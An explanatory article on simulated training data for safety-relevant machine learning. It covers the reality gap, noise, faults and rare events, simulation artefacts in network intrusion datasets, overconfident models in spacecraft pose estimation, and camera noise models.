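# Simulated training data that is too clean: realism, added noise and simulation time in safety-relevant machine learning

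## What is simulated training data, and what does it leave out?

Simulated training data is data generated by a simulator, a computer program that imitates part of the world. Developers use it to train machine-learning systems, and often to test them, when real recordings are scarce, expensive or dangerous to obtain. It is one form of synthetic data, which is data produced by a program instead of by measurement. The simulator takes a description of a situation and the rules for how that situation changes, computes what happens next, and records the result. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, call this record a simulation trace. The learning system receives these traces as its examples.

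A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are all the situations in which it has to work. A scenario is one simulated situation, with a specific value for each thing that can vary, such as the car's speed, the distance to a pedestrian or the weather. A parking assistant has a narrower range of operating conditions than a robot taxi, but both face far more scenarios than anyone could act out on a test track.

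### From a scene to a labelled example

Simulators for machines that move have much the same parts. A scene contains the shapes and materials of everything present. A physics engine moves the objects, and a sensor model computes what a camera or another instrument would register. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, condenses this into two probability rules:

sₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | sₜ, aₜ)  and  oₜ ~ O( · | sₜ)

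Here s is the state of the simulated world at a given time step, a is the machine's action, and o is its sensors' observation. P describes the physics, including masses, friction and the length of the time step. O describes the sensor, including its optics and noise. A simulated dataset also needs a set of starting situations and a test of whether a run counts as a success. P, O, the starting situations and the success test can each differ from reality.

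A lidar is a sensor that measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses. A simulator might produce a lidar frame of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb ahead of a moving car. Its physics engine moves both of them a little at every time step. Its sensor model then draws a straight line from the sensor in each direction the laser would fire and finds the first surface the line meets. The length of each line is one distance reading, and the readings together form a cloud of points, which is the frame. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, computes its lidar readings this way.

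The program can label the data with almost no extra work. Because it placed the pedestrian in the scene, it can look up which object each line struck, tag every point on the pedestrian's coat, and record the pedestrian's exact position and speed. The point cloud and its tags make one training example. A person annotating a real frame would have to judge from the points alone which belong to the coat and which to the railing behind it.

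### What simulated and real data each offer

Simulation provides exact labels and makes training safer. A legged robot must fall many times to learn to get up, and simulated falls break nothing. Developers can also restore a saved state and run it again with a different action or a more slippery floor, which they cannot do in a physical test.

The argument from scale is even stronger for road vehicles. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, that road tests alone cannot establish that a driving system is acceptably safe. A company would need to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that its system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers, and a change to the software can require new evidence. The tests would also expose other road users to the failures the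 company is looking for.

The comparison below draws on *Physical AI*.

| | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Millions of runs; scene building and computing time dominate the cost | Each run takes equipment, staff and time to reset |
| Labels | Exact for every object in the scene | People or other software must estimate them |
| Sensor readings | Only as realistic as the sensor model | Include noise, gaps and drifting calibration |
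| Physics | Only the effects that somebody modelled | All effects, including those nobody has identified |
| Dangerous situations | Available on demand and repeatable | Rare, costly and sometimes unsafe to record |

Real data is scarce, and developers want it to train the system, tune the simulator and check both, but they cannot use the same recordings for all of this. If a team tunes its simulator until it reproduces a set of test drives, agreement with those drives is not independent evidence that the simulator is accurate.

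### Three places where idealisation enters

An over-idealised simulation omits noise, faults or variation that affect the system in real operation. Such omissions contribute to the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" more narrowly, for the difference between the two environments, and call the difference in results the performance gap. If J is the average score of a policy (the trained rule that turns observations into actions), the performance gap is |J(simulation) − J(reality)|. A policy that tolerates differences between the environments may have a small performance gap even if the simulator resembles reality only roughly, so developers do not need a perfect copy of the world.

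The simulated world can itself be idealised. Digital scenes tend to have clean layouts and simplified shapes. The people in them usually follow preset paths and react in basic ways, whereas real people hesitate, change their minds and behave irrationally. Many robot simulators treat every body as perfectly rigid and leave out the battery, although a real battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors. How a run starts and stops also affects what the data includes. If the simulator resets as soon as an object slips from a robot's grip, the training data contains no examples of recovery.

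Simulations can also leave out the sensor's flaws. A simple simulated camera has no lens flare and no distortion from reading out the image line by line, and it does not saturate when the sun is low. A simulated depth sensor may return a value for every pixel where a real one has holes on shiny surfaces. Simulated lidar has difficulty reproducing how the beam widens over distance and how materials that reflect poorly affect the signal. Delay is easy to overlook because it doesn't show in a single frame. In the example above, the car covers 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a frame that arrives that late shows the pedestrian 1.5 metres too far away.

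Finally, simulation often simplifies the machine's own actions. In most simulators, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, motors deliver the commanded force instantly and in exact proportion. Real motors lag, their gears have play, they barely respond to very small commands, and protective electronics cap their current. The trained policy's commands also often pass through further layers of control software before they reach the motor, including filters that the manufacturer does not disclose. If a policy has learned to correct its course with quick, fine movements, those corrections may come too late on real hardware and make the error worse.

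A simulator's errors can make a system look better or worse than it is. If the simulator is easier than reality, failures that would occur on the road never appear, which gives users false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that do not occur in reality, and Lambertenghi and colleagues describe how these false alarms lead engineers to work on defects of the simulator instead of defects of the car. Over-idealisation mainly produces false confidence, which is more dangerous than false alarms because nothing prompts anyone to look for the missed failures.

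### Random noise, systematic error, faults and rare events

A clean simulation leaves out several kinds of variation, and each needs its own remedy, so adding noise is not enough. For example, a distance reading from the lidar can be written as d + b + e, where d is the true distance, b is an error that stays the same from one reading to the next, and e is an error that changes every time and averages to zero.

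The changing part, e, is random noise. If it is typically 2 centimetres, the average of 100 independent readings will be off by about 0.2 centimetres, because averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n. Developers can imitate this noise by adding random numbers to the clean distances. Many simulators draw these numbers from a bell curve of fixed width, which is often too simple. Real sensor noise can depend on temperature, motion, lighting and the surface in view. Each error also often resembles the one before it, and averaging then helps much less.

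The constant part, b, is systematic error. A lidar mounted with a downward tilt of half a degree aims about 35 centimetres too low at 40 metres in every frame. Averaging does not remove this error, and random scatter in the training data does not represent it. A developer can measure the tilt and build it into the simulator, or give each simulated car its own small tilt and keep it fixed for the whole run. *Physical AI* gives a general rule of redrawing each quantity as often as it varies in reality, such as an object's mass once per run and sensor noise at every reading.

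A fault occurs when a part stops working as designed. For example, half the laser beams may go dark, or a loose cable may interrupt the data. The formula doesn't help in these cases, because there may be no reading at all. The simulator needs a model of how the part fails, when the failure begins and how long it lasts. The system also needs something to learn from the fault, such as to slow down when the data stops.

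In a rare event, every part works but the situation is unusual, such as a mattress lying in the lane or a person crossing a motorway on foot. Adding larger random errors to ordinary scenes will never produce such events. Somebody has to think of them, or find them in accident records, and put them into a scenario.

The borders between these kinds are not sharp. A worn bearing may cause a slowly growing systematic error for months and become a fault on the day it seizes. The division is still useful because engineers can waste a lot of effort on the wrong remedy. *Physical AI* makes a similar case for robots. A delayed command calls for recalibrating the interface, while an object that bends in reality but not in the simulator calls for a better physical model. An engineer cannot tell which of the two went wrong from a log that records only success or failure.

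### Why fidelity depends on the purpose

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the aspects of reality that matter for a stated purpose. The definition includes the purpose because the same simplification can be harmless for one question and ruin the results for another. For example, MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, lets touching bodies overlap slightly to keep the calculation smooth. This does no harm in many tasks, and with the right settings it can describe a rubber fingertip better than a rigid model would. But when a robot has to fit a part into a tight hole, the simulated part may slide in where the real one would jam.

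*SimFusion* (2026) compares two simulations of automated emergency braking. The slower one computes lidar readings and detailed vehicle physics. The faster one gives the braking software the true positions of everything around the car and moves the car by a simple geometric rule. Engineers can use the faster one to test whether the software brakes in time once it has located an obstacle, but not whether it can locate the obstacle.

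Practitioners seem to choose their tests on this basis. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts at nine companies that work on automated driving. One considered software simulation sufficient for some vehicle functions but not for hardware failures or delays, which require tests with physical components. The sample is small, and the researchers found seven of the participants through their own contacts, so the study shows how some experienced engineers reason but can't be generalized to the whole industry.

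Formal approval of simulators follows the same principle. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) describes an assessor who checks whether fidelity is sufficient for a declared use and does not demand the greatest possible realism. Below the sufficient level, the results no longer represent reality at all, which is worse than a loss of precision. A simulation can therefore be good enough for one decision and inadequate for another. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), on defences against disguised uncrewed boats, combines recorded ship movements with synthetic attack runs. These data were adequate for comparing checks on a boat's speed with checks on how fast it closes in, and for deciding which deserved more realistic tests, but not for estimating the chance of detecting a real attack.

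### Doyle's catch

Developers usually discover these problems late, after a successful demonstration. Alderson and Doyle (2010) observed in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that simulation and prototyping tools had become so powerful that engineers could easily "demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The safety researcher David Woods later named this problem Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. Woods pointed out that real conditions are usually far from ideal, so a system must be robust enough to work outside the demonstration.

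Alderson and Doyle explain that making an engineered system work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when parts vary, the environment changes and the system grows. An idealised demonstration tests that small fraction and gives little information about the rest. They also define a property of a system as robust if it does not change under a given set of disturbances, so a claim of robustness means little until somebody names the disturbances. A simulation that contains none of those disturbances cannot support the claim.

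Their example of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows how specific the disturbances have to be. The flight computer crashed shortly after launch, and the backup could not take over because it had crashed moments earlier from the same fault in code left over from the Ariane 4. A simulation in which the two computers failed independently would have shown the backup taking over.

Doyle's catch is an observation about engineering practice. Alderson and Doyle made it in the introduction to a theoretical paper and did not measure how often idealised demonstrations mislead. The catch does not rule out simulated training. According to *Physical AI*, walking-robot policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real machines without further training. Their developers, however, had restored some of what a clean simulation leaves out by varying the simulated physics at random and using motor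 models learned from data.

Anyone simulating training data has to make three decisions. The first is what noise to add, where and how much, which roboticists were already studying in 1995 with a small wheeled robot called the Khepera. The second is which rare events to include, since nobody can list them all and a model trained on frequent accidents may overestimate how likely they are. The third is how to use limited simulation time, since detailed physics and sensing slow each run and leave time for fewer scenarios. More detail is not always the best use of that time. In experiments by Dai and colleagues (2025), which *Physical AI* reviews, robot policies trained in many loose variations of a scene succeeded in the real scene 90% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained in a single faithful copy. The faithful copy might well produce better results for a task such as fitting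 a part into a tight hole, where success depends on accurate contact physics.

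## Why does a model trained on data that is too clean fail in use?

Training fits a model to the examples it receives. If those examples come from an over-idealised simulation, the model will suit the simulation rather than reality. It may rely too heavily on a measurement that is precise only in simulation, or learn simulation artefacts, which are regularities that exist only because of the simulator's design. In use, its confidence may then stay high while its accuracy drops, so that nobody notices the failure.

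### Too much weight on the wrong signal

Suppose a detector uses two noisy measurements, A and B, to decide whether an obstacle lies ahead. An obstacle raises A by 1 on average and B by 2. The standard deviation, which gives the typical size of the noise, is 0.5 for B in both simulation and reality. The simulated sensor A is almost perfect, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the real one has a standard deviation of 1.0.

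The detector multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and reports an obstacle if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the noise follows a bell curve, the two sensors err independently and an obstacle is present half the time, the best value for each sensor's weight is proportional to its separation divided by the square of its standard deviation.

| | Best weight in simulation | Best weight in reality |
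|---|---|---|
| Measurement A | 1 / 0.1² = 100 | 1 / 1.0² = 1 |
| Measurement B | 2 / 0.5² = 8 | 2 / 0.5² = 8 |

Training in simulation makes A count more than twelve times as much as B, although B should count eight times as much as A. The error rate depends on how far apart the average sums with and without an obstacle are, relative to the noise in the sum. With weights of 100 for A and 8 for B, the averages are 100 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 116 apart. The noise in simulation has a standard deviation of √(100² × 0.1² + 8² × 0.5²), or about 10.8. The threshold lies halfway between the averages, more than five standard deviations from each, so the predicted error rate is about 4 in 100 million.

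In reality the distance is still 116, but the noise is √(100² × 1.0² + 8² × 0.5²), or about 100. The threshold is therefore 0.58 standard deviations from each average, and the detector is wrong about 28% of the time. With weights of 1 and 8 it would be wrong about 2% of the time. A detector that ignored A would be wrong 2.3% of the time, so the clean simulation of sensor A raised the error rate far more than leaving the sensor out would have. More simulated examples would not help, because they would only bring the weights closer to 100 and 8.

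Real models have millions of weights, but training pushes them in the same way towards using whatever separates the classes most cleanly. Controllers trained in a noise-free simulation can likewise come to depend on measurements more precise than any real sensor can provide.

Something similar may happen with images. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a medical robot's recognition of injuries. They had only 362 photographs of actors and manikins with simulated wounds, so they used several image generators to extend the training set to 2,000 images per class. Many of the generated images were unrealistically clean, without bad lighting, awkward camera angles or dirt over the wound, and some were easier to classify than real photographs. Across five tasks, no generator consistently beat AugMix,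 a standard method that distorts and blends copies of the real photographs. This result fits the two-sensor example but doesn't show that cleanliness was the cause, because some generators also copied their training images or produced impossible anatomy.

### Simulation artefacts in network data

Measurement A did indicate an obstacle, but an artefact has nothing to do with the task, so a model that relies on one may have learned nothing useful. The best-documented case comes from computer security.

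In 1998 and 1999 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored evaluations of programs that detect attacks on computer networks. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the organisers generated artificial background traffic and launched attacks within it. For the 1999 evaluation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory supplied two weeks of attack-free traffic, one week with labelled attacks and two test weeks with 201 attacks. The attack-free weeks were meant for anomaly detectors, which learn from examples of normal traffic and raise an alarm when something unfamiliar appears, so the quality of those examples limits how well the detectors work.

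In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the attack-free weeks with traffic from a university server. They counted the different values in each part of the incoming traffic.

| Part of the traffic | Different values in simulation | Different values in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside computers opening a connection | 29 | 24,924 |
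| Time-to-live counter | 9 | 177 |
| Window size (how much data the sender can receive at once) | 7 | 523 |
| Programs named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Versions of the secure-login program SSH | 1 | 32 |

The real sample contained about four times as many connection requests, which accounts for some, but not most, of the difference. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so few were left to appear later. In the real traffic, 53% of the addresses appeared only in the second half of the recording. Real traffic also included damaged packets, packets split into fragments and web requests with misspelt keywords such as "Connnection". The simulation had none of these, although its developers had deliberately injected some errors.

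The time-to-live counter shows how such regularity can reveal an attack. The sending computer sets the counter to a standard value, and every router reduces it by one. The value therefore depends on the sender's operating system and the length of the route, not on whether the packet is hostile. But Lincoln Laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even where the packets carried the same source address. Mahoney and Chan believe this is why the counter on many hostile packets was one lower than on the background traffic. Seven unrelated attacks had values of 253 or 126, which never occurred in the training weeks, so a detector could flag all seven without any information about what an attack does.

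To demonstrate the problem, Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte of each packet that opens a connection, records which values occur in training and raises an alarm at any new value. Using the third byte of the source address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The best four of the 18 systems in the official evaluation had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic, the one-byte detector detected no attacks.

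They repeated the comparison with five serious anomaly detectors, four of which they had developed. They also judged whether each detection had a plausible reason. For example, a new source address is not a plausible reason to suspect a visitor to a public web server, because these servers get new visitors all the time.

| Detector | Attacks found in simulated traffic | With a plausible reason | Attacks found in mixed traffic | With a plausible reason |
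|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

The limit was 200 false alarms for SPADE and 100 for the other four detectors. All five lost more than half of their detections, and the share of remaining detections with a plausible reason rose in every case. Artefacts alone cannot explain the losses, because many plausible detections also disappeared. Real traffic contains more unusual but harmless activity, so a detector with a fixed limit on false alarms needs a stricter threshold and misses more attacks. Clean background traffic had therefore inflated the detectors' results in two ways, by making attacks look unusual for irrelevant reasons and by making everything else look normal.

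The exact numbers depend on Mahoney and Chan's rules for plausibility, which they call somewhat subjective, and on real traffic from only one server. That traffic also contained some unlabelled attacks, which may have hidden a few of the simulated ones. Still, most of the lost detections were ones their own systems had made, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Later datasets have the same weakness. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) describe it in UNSW-NB15, a widely used dataset whose attacks and harmless traffic again came from different machines. They removed suspicious features in stages and tested detectors on the network that had supplied the training data and on a different one. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

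Without the time-to-live values, the detector scored 0.997 on its own network and 0.05 on the other. Removing the packet lengths as well lowered the second score to 0.03. That score rose to 0.81 only after Atif and Ali also removed three features describing connection flags and window sizes, while the score on the original network was still 0.997. Removing only the artefact that was already known was therefore not enough, and a developer who looked only at the original network would have seen almost no difference between a useless detector and a fairly good one.

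An orderly experiment can produce artefacts even without artificial traffic patterns. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined recordings from a test network of household and industrial devices. A single machine produced 99.5% of the attack records, excluding one type of attack that passes through other devices. The experimenters had also recorded each type of attack in a separate period. When Roy and Minu added the recording times to the features, the average score of one tree-based model rose from 93% to 99%, because it could use the date to rule out most of the harmless traffic. A linear model gained nothing, because it cannot single out separate periods. More flexible models can therefore be more vulnerable to this kind of artefact.

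*Network Intrusion Datasets*, a 2025 survey, recommends trying simple models before deep learning. On most cybersecurity datasets, even a single-rule model does well because individual features correlate too closely with the labels. A high score from such a model is a reason to inspect the data before training anything larger.

### High confidence in wrong answers

Training data that is too clean can destroy a model's confidence calibration, which is the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Calibration matters because a wrong answer does less harm if low confidence warns the user. In the two-sensor example, the detector also uses the distance between the sum and the threshold to calculate the odds that its answer is right. Because it relies on the simulated noise level, half of its wrong answers in reality would have calculated odds of more than 10²¹ to 1 in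 their favour.

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) measured this loss of calibration in spacecraft navigation. A spacecraft approaching a satellite has to estimate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. Labelled photographs of a particular satellite in orbit rarely exist, so developers train on rendered images. The SPEED+ benchmark provides about 60,000 of these for the satellite Tango, along with about 9,500 photographs of a physical mock-up. The laboratory lit the mock-up with soft, diffuse light like that reflected from the Earth for 6,740 of the photographs (the "lightbox" set), and with a harsh, parallel beam like direct sunlight for the other 2,791 (the "sunlamp" set).

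The rendering software uses a fast approximation of how light reflects from foil and metal. It does not reproduce sharp highlights, hard shadows or the way a camera sensor saturates in bright light. The synthetic and real images cover the same range of distances, so Dolgov attributes the extra difficulty of the real images to their appearance.

Dolgov trained a fairly simple pose estimator on 28,000 synthetic images. It had an image network that had already learned general visual features from ordinary photographs, followed by a small output network. Dolgov compared four versions, which combined two choices. The image network was either frozen, so that only the output network learned, or had its last stage trained too. The training images were either the originals or augmented ones, randomly altered to prepare the model for harsh lighting. Dolgov trained each version three times with different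 random seeds and used no real images in this training or in choosing the model.

To measure confidence, Dolgov used conformal regions. The method measures a trained model's error on fresh calibration images with known answers, in this case 1,000 synthetic ones, and finds the value that about 90% of the errors do not exceed. If that value is 30 degrees, the region for each new image contains all orientations within 30 degrees of the model's answer. Such regions contain the true answer at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is, provided that the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images. Exchangeable means roughly that both sets come from the same source and that the order of the images carries no information. Real photographs do not meet this condition if the calibration images are synthetic.

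The table gives the average orientation error in radians. One radian is about 57 degrees, and random guessing gives an average error of about 2.2 radians. The last two columns show how often the 90% regions contained the true orientation, as a range over the three runs.

| Image network | Augmented images | Error, synthetic | Error, lightbox | Error, sunlamp | Coverage, lightbox | Coverage, sunlamp |
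|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 1.03 | 1.76 | 1.99 | 64–72% | 53–65% |
| Frozen | Yes | 1.18 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Last stage trained | No | 0.32 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Last stage trained | Yes | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.47 | 33–38% | 13–15% |

On fresh synthetic images, the regions for orientation contained the right answer 89–91% of the time, as intended. For the two more accurate versions, coverage fell to 21–38% on lightbox images and 9–15% on sunlamp images. A navigation system could not have told which of these estimates were wrong. Without augmentation, the regions would have had to grow from about 0.5 to 2.8 radians to restore 90% coverage on sunlamp images, and would then have contained 78% of all possible orientations.

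The frozen versions look better calibrated only because their regions were so large, covering roughly half of all orientations, which is too imprecise for navigation. As the estimator improved on synthetic images, its regions shrank much faster than its real errors did, so the better model's regions were more misleading.

Under the sunlamp, the version with a trained last stage and no augmentation estimated that distant satellites were much closer than they were, an especially dangerous error. Its regions contained the true position for 58% of the nearest fifth of targets but only 0.1% of the farthest fifth.

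These regions had the same angular size for every image, so they could not widen for a difficult photograph. Dolgov's results show that a calibration on synthetic data does not carry over to real data, but a method that estimates uncertainty separately for each image might still have given some warning. Dolgov also tried adapting the network's internal normalisation to unlabelled real photographs. This reduced the orientation error, but coverage rose only to 24–40% on lightbox and 11–20% on sunlamp, because the size of the regions still came from synthetic images.

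### Which improvements carried over to real images

Whether an improvement in simulation helped in reality depended on how Dolgov had achieved it. An early version with a frozen image network learned from 4,000 images and used a cruder summary of each. Moving to 28,000 images and fuller summaries reduced the synthetic error from 1.65 to 1.03 radians. The lightbox error fell by about a third as much, from 1.96 to 1.76. The sunlamp error fell from 2.04 to 1.99, a change too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

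Training the last stage of the image network let it adapt its visual features to the satellite. This was much more useful than giving a frozen network more examples, which barely helped under harsh light. Training the last stage cut the synthetic error by a further 0.71 radians, and 83% of that gain carried over to lightbox and 63% to sunlamp, so synthetic improvements can transfer. Even then, the average sunlamp error was almost 90 degrees.

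Augmentation had an equally uneven effect. Dolgov varied the brightness and contrast of the training images, added soft glare, blur and random noise, and erased small patches. When the last stage was trainable, augmentation reduced the lightbox error by about 15% in all three runs. The sunlamp error rose in one run and fell in two, with no clear effect overall. With a frozen network, augmentation helped more on sunlamp than on lightbox, but increased the error on synthetic images.

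Dolgov's explanation is that the alterations imitate gentle changes in lighting, which resemble the lightbox more than the hard shadows and saturated patches under the sunlamp. Brightness measurements support this, since the augmented images were closer to the lightbox photographs than to the sunlamp ones, though not very close to either. Dolgov had also expected that the blur, noise and glare were limiting the model's performance on sunlamp, but removing them did not clearly improve it. Three runs were too few to settle the matter, since repeating one run on different hardware changed its sunlamp error by 0.14 radians, about as much as the effects under study.

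Dolgov tested a basic estimator on small images, and more elaborate methods close much more of the gap on SPEED+. But strong systems have also lost accuracy on real images. Dolgov reports that in a 2019 contest on an earlier version of the benchmark, the ten best teams' errors were 2.7 to 40 times as large on real images as on synthetic ones. The contest ranked teams on synthetic images, and the winner's error was 40 times as large on real images, where it placed third of the ten.

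### How much a synthetic test score can predict

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) give a mathematical reason for such failures in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* They consider a model that sorts inputs into two classes and assume that the correct labels follow the same rule in synthetic and real data. If the synthetic data covers everything that occurs in reality, without making any of it too rare, learning from it also works for real data, only more slowly. But if some real inputs lie outside the synthetic data, a sufficiently flexible model can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on those inputs. No test that uses only synthetic data can distinguish this model from a good one, even with unlimited examples.

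A flexible model can change its answer abruptly between two neighbouring inputs, so it can fail in use even if its synthetic training data lies close to the real data. If the model's output can change only gradually, a guarantee is possible. A model that is right on the synthetic examples must then also be right near them, and the remaining risk is the chance that a real input lies too far from all of them.

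Odunlami and colleagues deliberately built a model that does well on synthetic images and fails on real ones. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, producing 32,200 synthetic images. They trained models on these images with correct labels and on the real photographs with inverted labels. One of these models was wrong on at most 0.5% of the synthetic images and 99.25% of the real ones. Another model could tell real images from synthetic ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two hardly overlap, however realistic the synthetic ones look to people.

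Nobody would train a model with inverted labels by accident, and the results for ordinary training are more reassuring. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different networks on synthetic images alone. Networks that made fewer errors on synthetic images tended to make fewer on real ones too, and for one generator the synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in the real error. Odunlami and colleagues cannot fully explain why ordinary networks perform so much better than the theory requires.

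Synthetic scores can therefore be useful for ranking similar models. They are much less reliable for measuring how good a model is, because error outside the synthetic data can fall much less than synthetic error does. Among six of Dolgov's models with a frozen image network, each radian of improvement on synthetic images came with an average improvement of only 0.11 radians under the sunlamp.

### When synthetic data matches real data

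Synthetic training data sometimes works as well as real data or better. Zhang, Liu and Gao (2026) report such a case in *Enhancing AVM-based parking-slot detection with synthetic data*. Their detectors locate parking spaces in a top-down view of a car's surroundings, stitched together from several camera images. To make new training images, they erased the ground markings from real ones, filled the gaps with matching road surface and painted in new parking spaces with random positions, shapes, colours and textures. They also varied the brightness, added noise and blended the lines into the background.

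The researchers produced about 300,000 synthetic images from 2,550 real training images and tested three detectors on 1,274 real images of other scenes. In the table, precision is the share of reported parking spaces that exist, and recall is the share of existing spaces that the detector finds.

| Training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 91–96% | 83–93% |
| All synthetic images | 43–49% | 52–56% |
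| 24,000 selected synthetic images | 92–96% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images plus 40% of the real ones | 93–98% | 84–94% |

After training on the selected synthetic images alone, all three detectors were 0.5 to 1.3 points more precise than after training on real images. However, they missed a third of the parking spaces, clearly more than after training on real images. Adding real images raised both precision and the share of spaces found above the results for real images alone. The small gains in precision may be slightly overstated, because 24,000 was the number of images that gave the best results, apparently on the same test images.

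The study differs from the spacecraft case because much of its synthetic data came from real recordings, including the road surface, the shadows and the camera flaws. Only the painted lines were artificial, and flat lines on the ground are much easier to imitate than sunlight on crumpled foil. Zhang, Liu and Gao also used real data to select the synthetic images. They trained a model on real images and kept the synthetic ones on which its predictions came closest to the known positions of the lines. Without this filter, more than half of the reported parking spaces were false.

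Most of the missed parking spaces seem to result from the randomly drawn outlines, the only part of the data that was invented. When the researchers reused the outlines of real parking spaces instead, one detector's recall rose from 66% to 95% and its precision from 96% to more than 99%. Both were higher than after training on the original images.

Fully rendered images can also come close to real ones if the conditions are easy to control. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), models trained only on synthetic images were used to detect industrial parts. On a standard detection score out of 100, the two best models scored 4 to 7 points lower on real images than on synthetic ones. They scored 14 to 16 points lower on a stricter measure that also depends on how precisely each object is outlined. Adding five real images to 4,000 synthetic ones raised the standard score above 98.

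A few real images can help a lot because they contain noise and irregularities that nobody had to identify or model. Teams without such images have to choose which disturbances to add.

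## What kind of noise should be added, and at what point?

Noise injection means deliberately adding random disturbances to simulated data. It works best if the disturbances resemble those of the real system and enter at the same point. In the two-sensor example, an almost perfect simulated sensor A led to a detector that was wrong 28% of the time in reality. The simulated A has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.01, and the real one has a variance of 1. The variances of independent errors add, so adding noise with a variance of 0.99 makes the simulated A match the real one. Training then finds the weights 1 and 8, and the error rate falls to 2%, the best possible with these two sensors.

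A developer who does not know which sensor is too clean might add the same noise to both. The variance of B then rises from 0.25 to 1.24, and its best weight falls from 8 to 2 / 1.24, or about 1.6. The detector relies too little on B and is wrong about 5% of the time in reality. That is far better than 28%, but worse than the 2.3% it would achieve by ignoring A. The simulated test is also misleading, because its error rate is about 15% as a result of noise that the real B does not have.

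### The main noise models

In the table, x is the true value, y is the recorded value, and t counts the time steps.

| Disturbance | Model | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | y = x + e, where e follows a bell curve of fixed width | Many small, independent errors |
| Camera noise | Variance of y = a × signal + b | Random arrival of light, plus noise from the electronics |
| Saturation and quantisation | y = the noisy value, cut off at the maximum and rounded | The limited range and resolution of digital readings |
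| Bias and drift | yₜ = xₜ + bₜ + eₜ, where bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + a small random step | A zero point that is slightly wrong and slowly changes |
| Missing return | No value, with a probability that depends on the surface and angle | A laser pulse that comes back too weak to detect |
| Delay | yₜ = xₜ₋ₖ | Processing and transmission that take k time steps |
| Persistent fault | Starts with probability λΔt and ends with probability Δt/τ at each step | Blackouts, interference and wrong readings that last |

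Gaussian noise is the usual default because it needs only one number, the standard deviation, but many sensor errors vary in strength or depend on earlier errors.

### Camera noise depends on brightness

Light reaches a pixel as individual photons at random moments, so the count varies even if the scene does not change. The variance of this shot noise is proportional to the brightness. The electronics add read noise, which is present even in complete darkness. According to *Neural Camera Simulators* (2021), the variance of the combined noise in a raw image is a × signal + b, and developers can take a and b from the camera's metadata.

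Suppose raw values run from 0 to 1,023, with a = 0.5 and b = 4. A dark pixel with a signal of 10 has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. A bright pixel with a signal of 792 has a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 everywhere would be half as strong as it should be in the bright area and more than three times as strong as it should be in the dark area, where it could hide a pedestrian that the real camera would still pick up.

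A simulator also has to add the noise before it cuts off the values and rounds them. At a signal of 1,000 the standard deviation is about 22, so about 15% of the readings would exceed 1,023. The camera records all of these as 1,023 (saturation) and rounds the others to whole numbers (quantisation). If the simulator adds noise last, patches that the real camera records as uniform white will look grainy.

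*Practical Deep Raw Image Denoising on Mobile Devices* (2020) describes noise that enters both before and after the camera's amplifier. If the amplifier multiplies the signal by k, the noise variance at a pixel with expected value x is ax + b, where a = k and b = k²σ₁² + σ₂². Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the electronic noise before and after the amplifier. Doubling the amplification doubles a and quadruples the k²σ₁² term, but leaves σ₂² unchanged. Parameters from one ISO setting (the camera's sensitivity) are therefore wrong for another.

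The formula also stops working once the camera has adjusted and compressed the image, so a developer whose model receives finished images should add noise to a simulated raw image and then apply the camera's own processing. *SNIC* (2025) reports that some cameras, such as the one in the iPhone 11 Pro, alter the noise even in raw images, depending on the scene. In dim light, the electronics also produce horizontal bands and more extreme errors than a bell curve would predict, which *Progressive Joint Low-light Enhancement and Noise Removal for Raw Images* (2021) models separately. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) samples the noise from the electronics directly from the real sensor instead of using a formula. A single shot supplies more than a million noise values.

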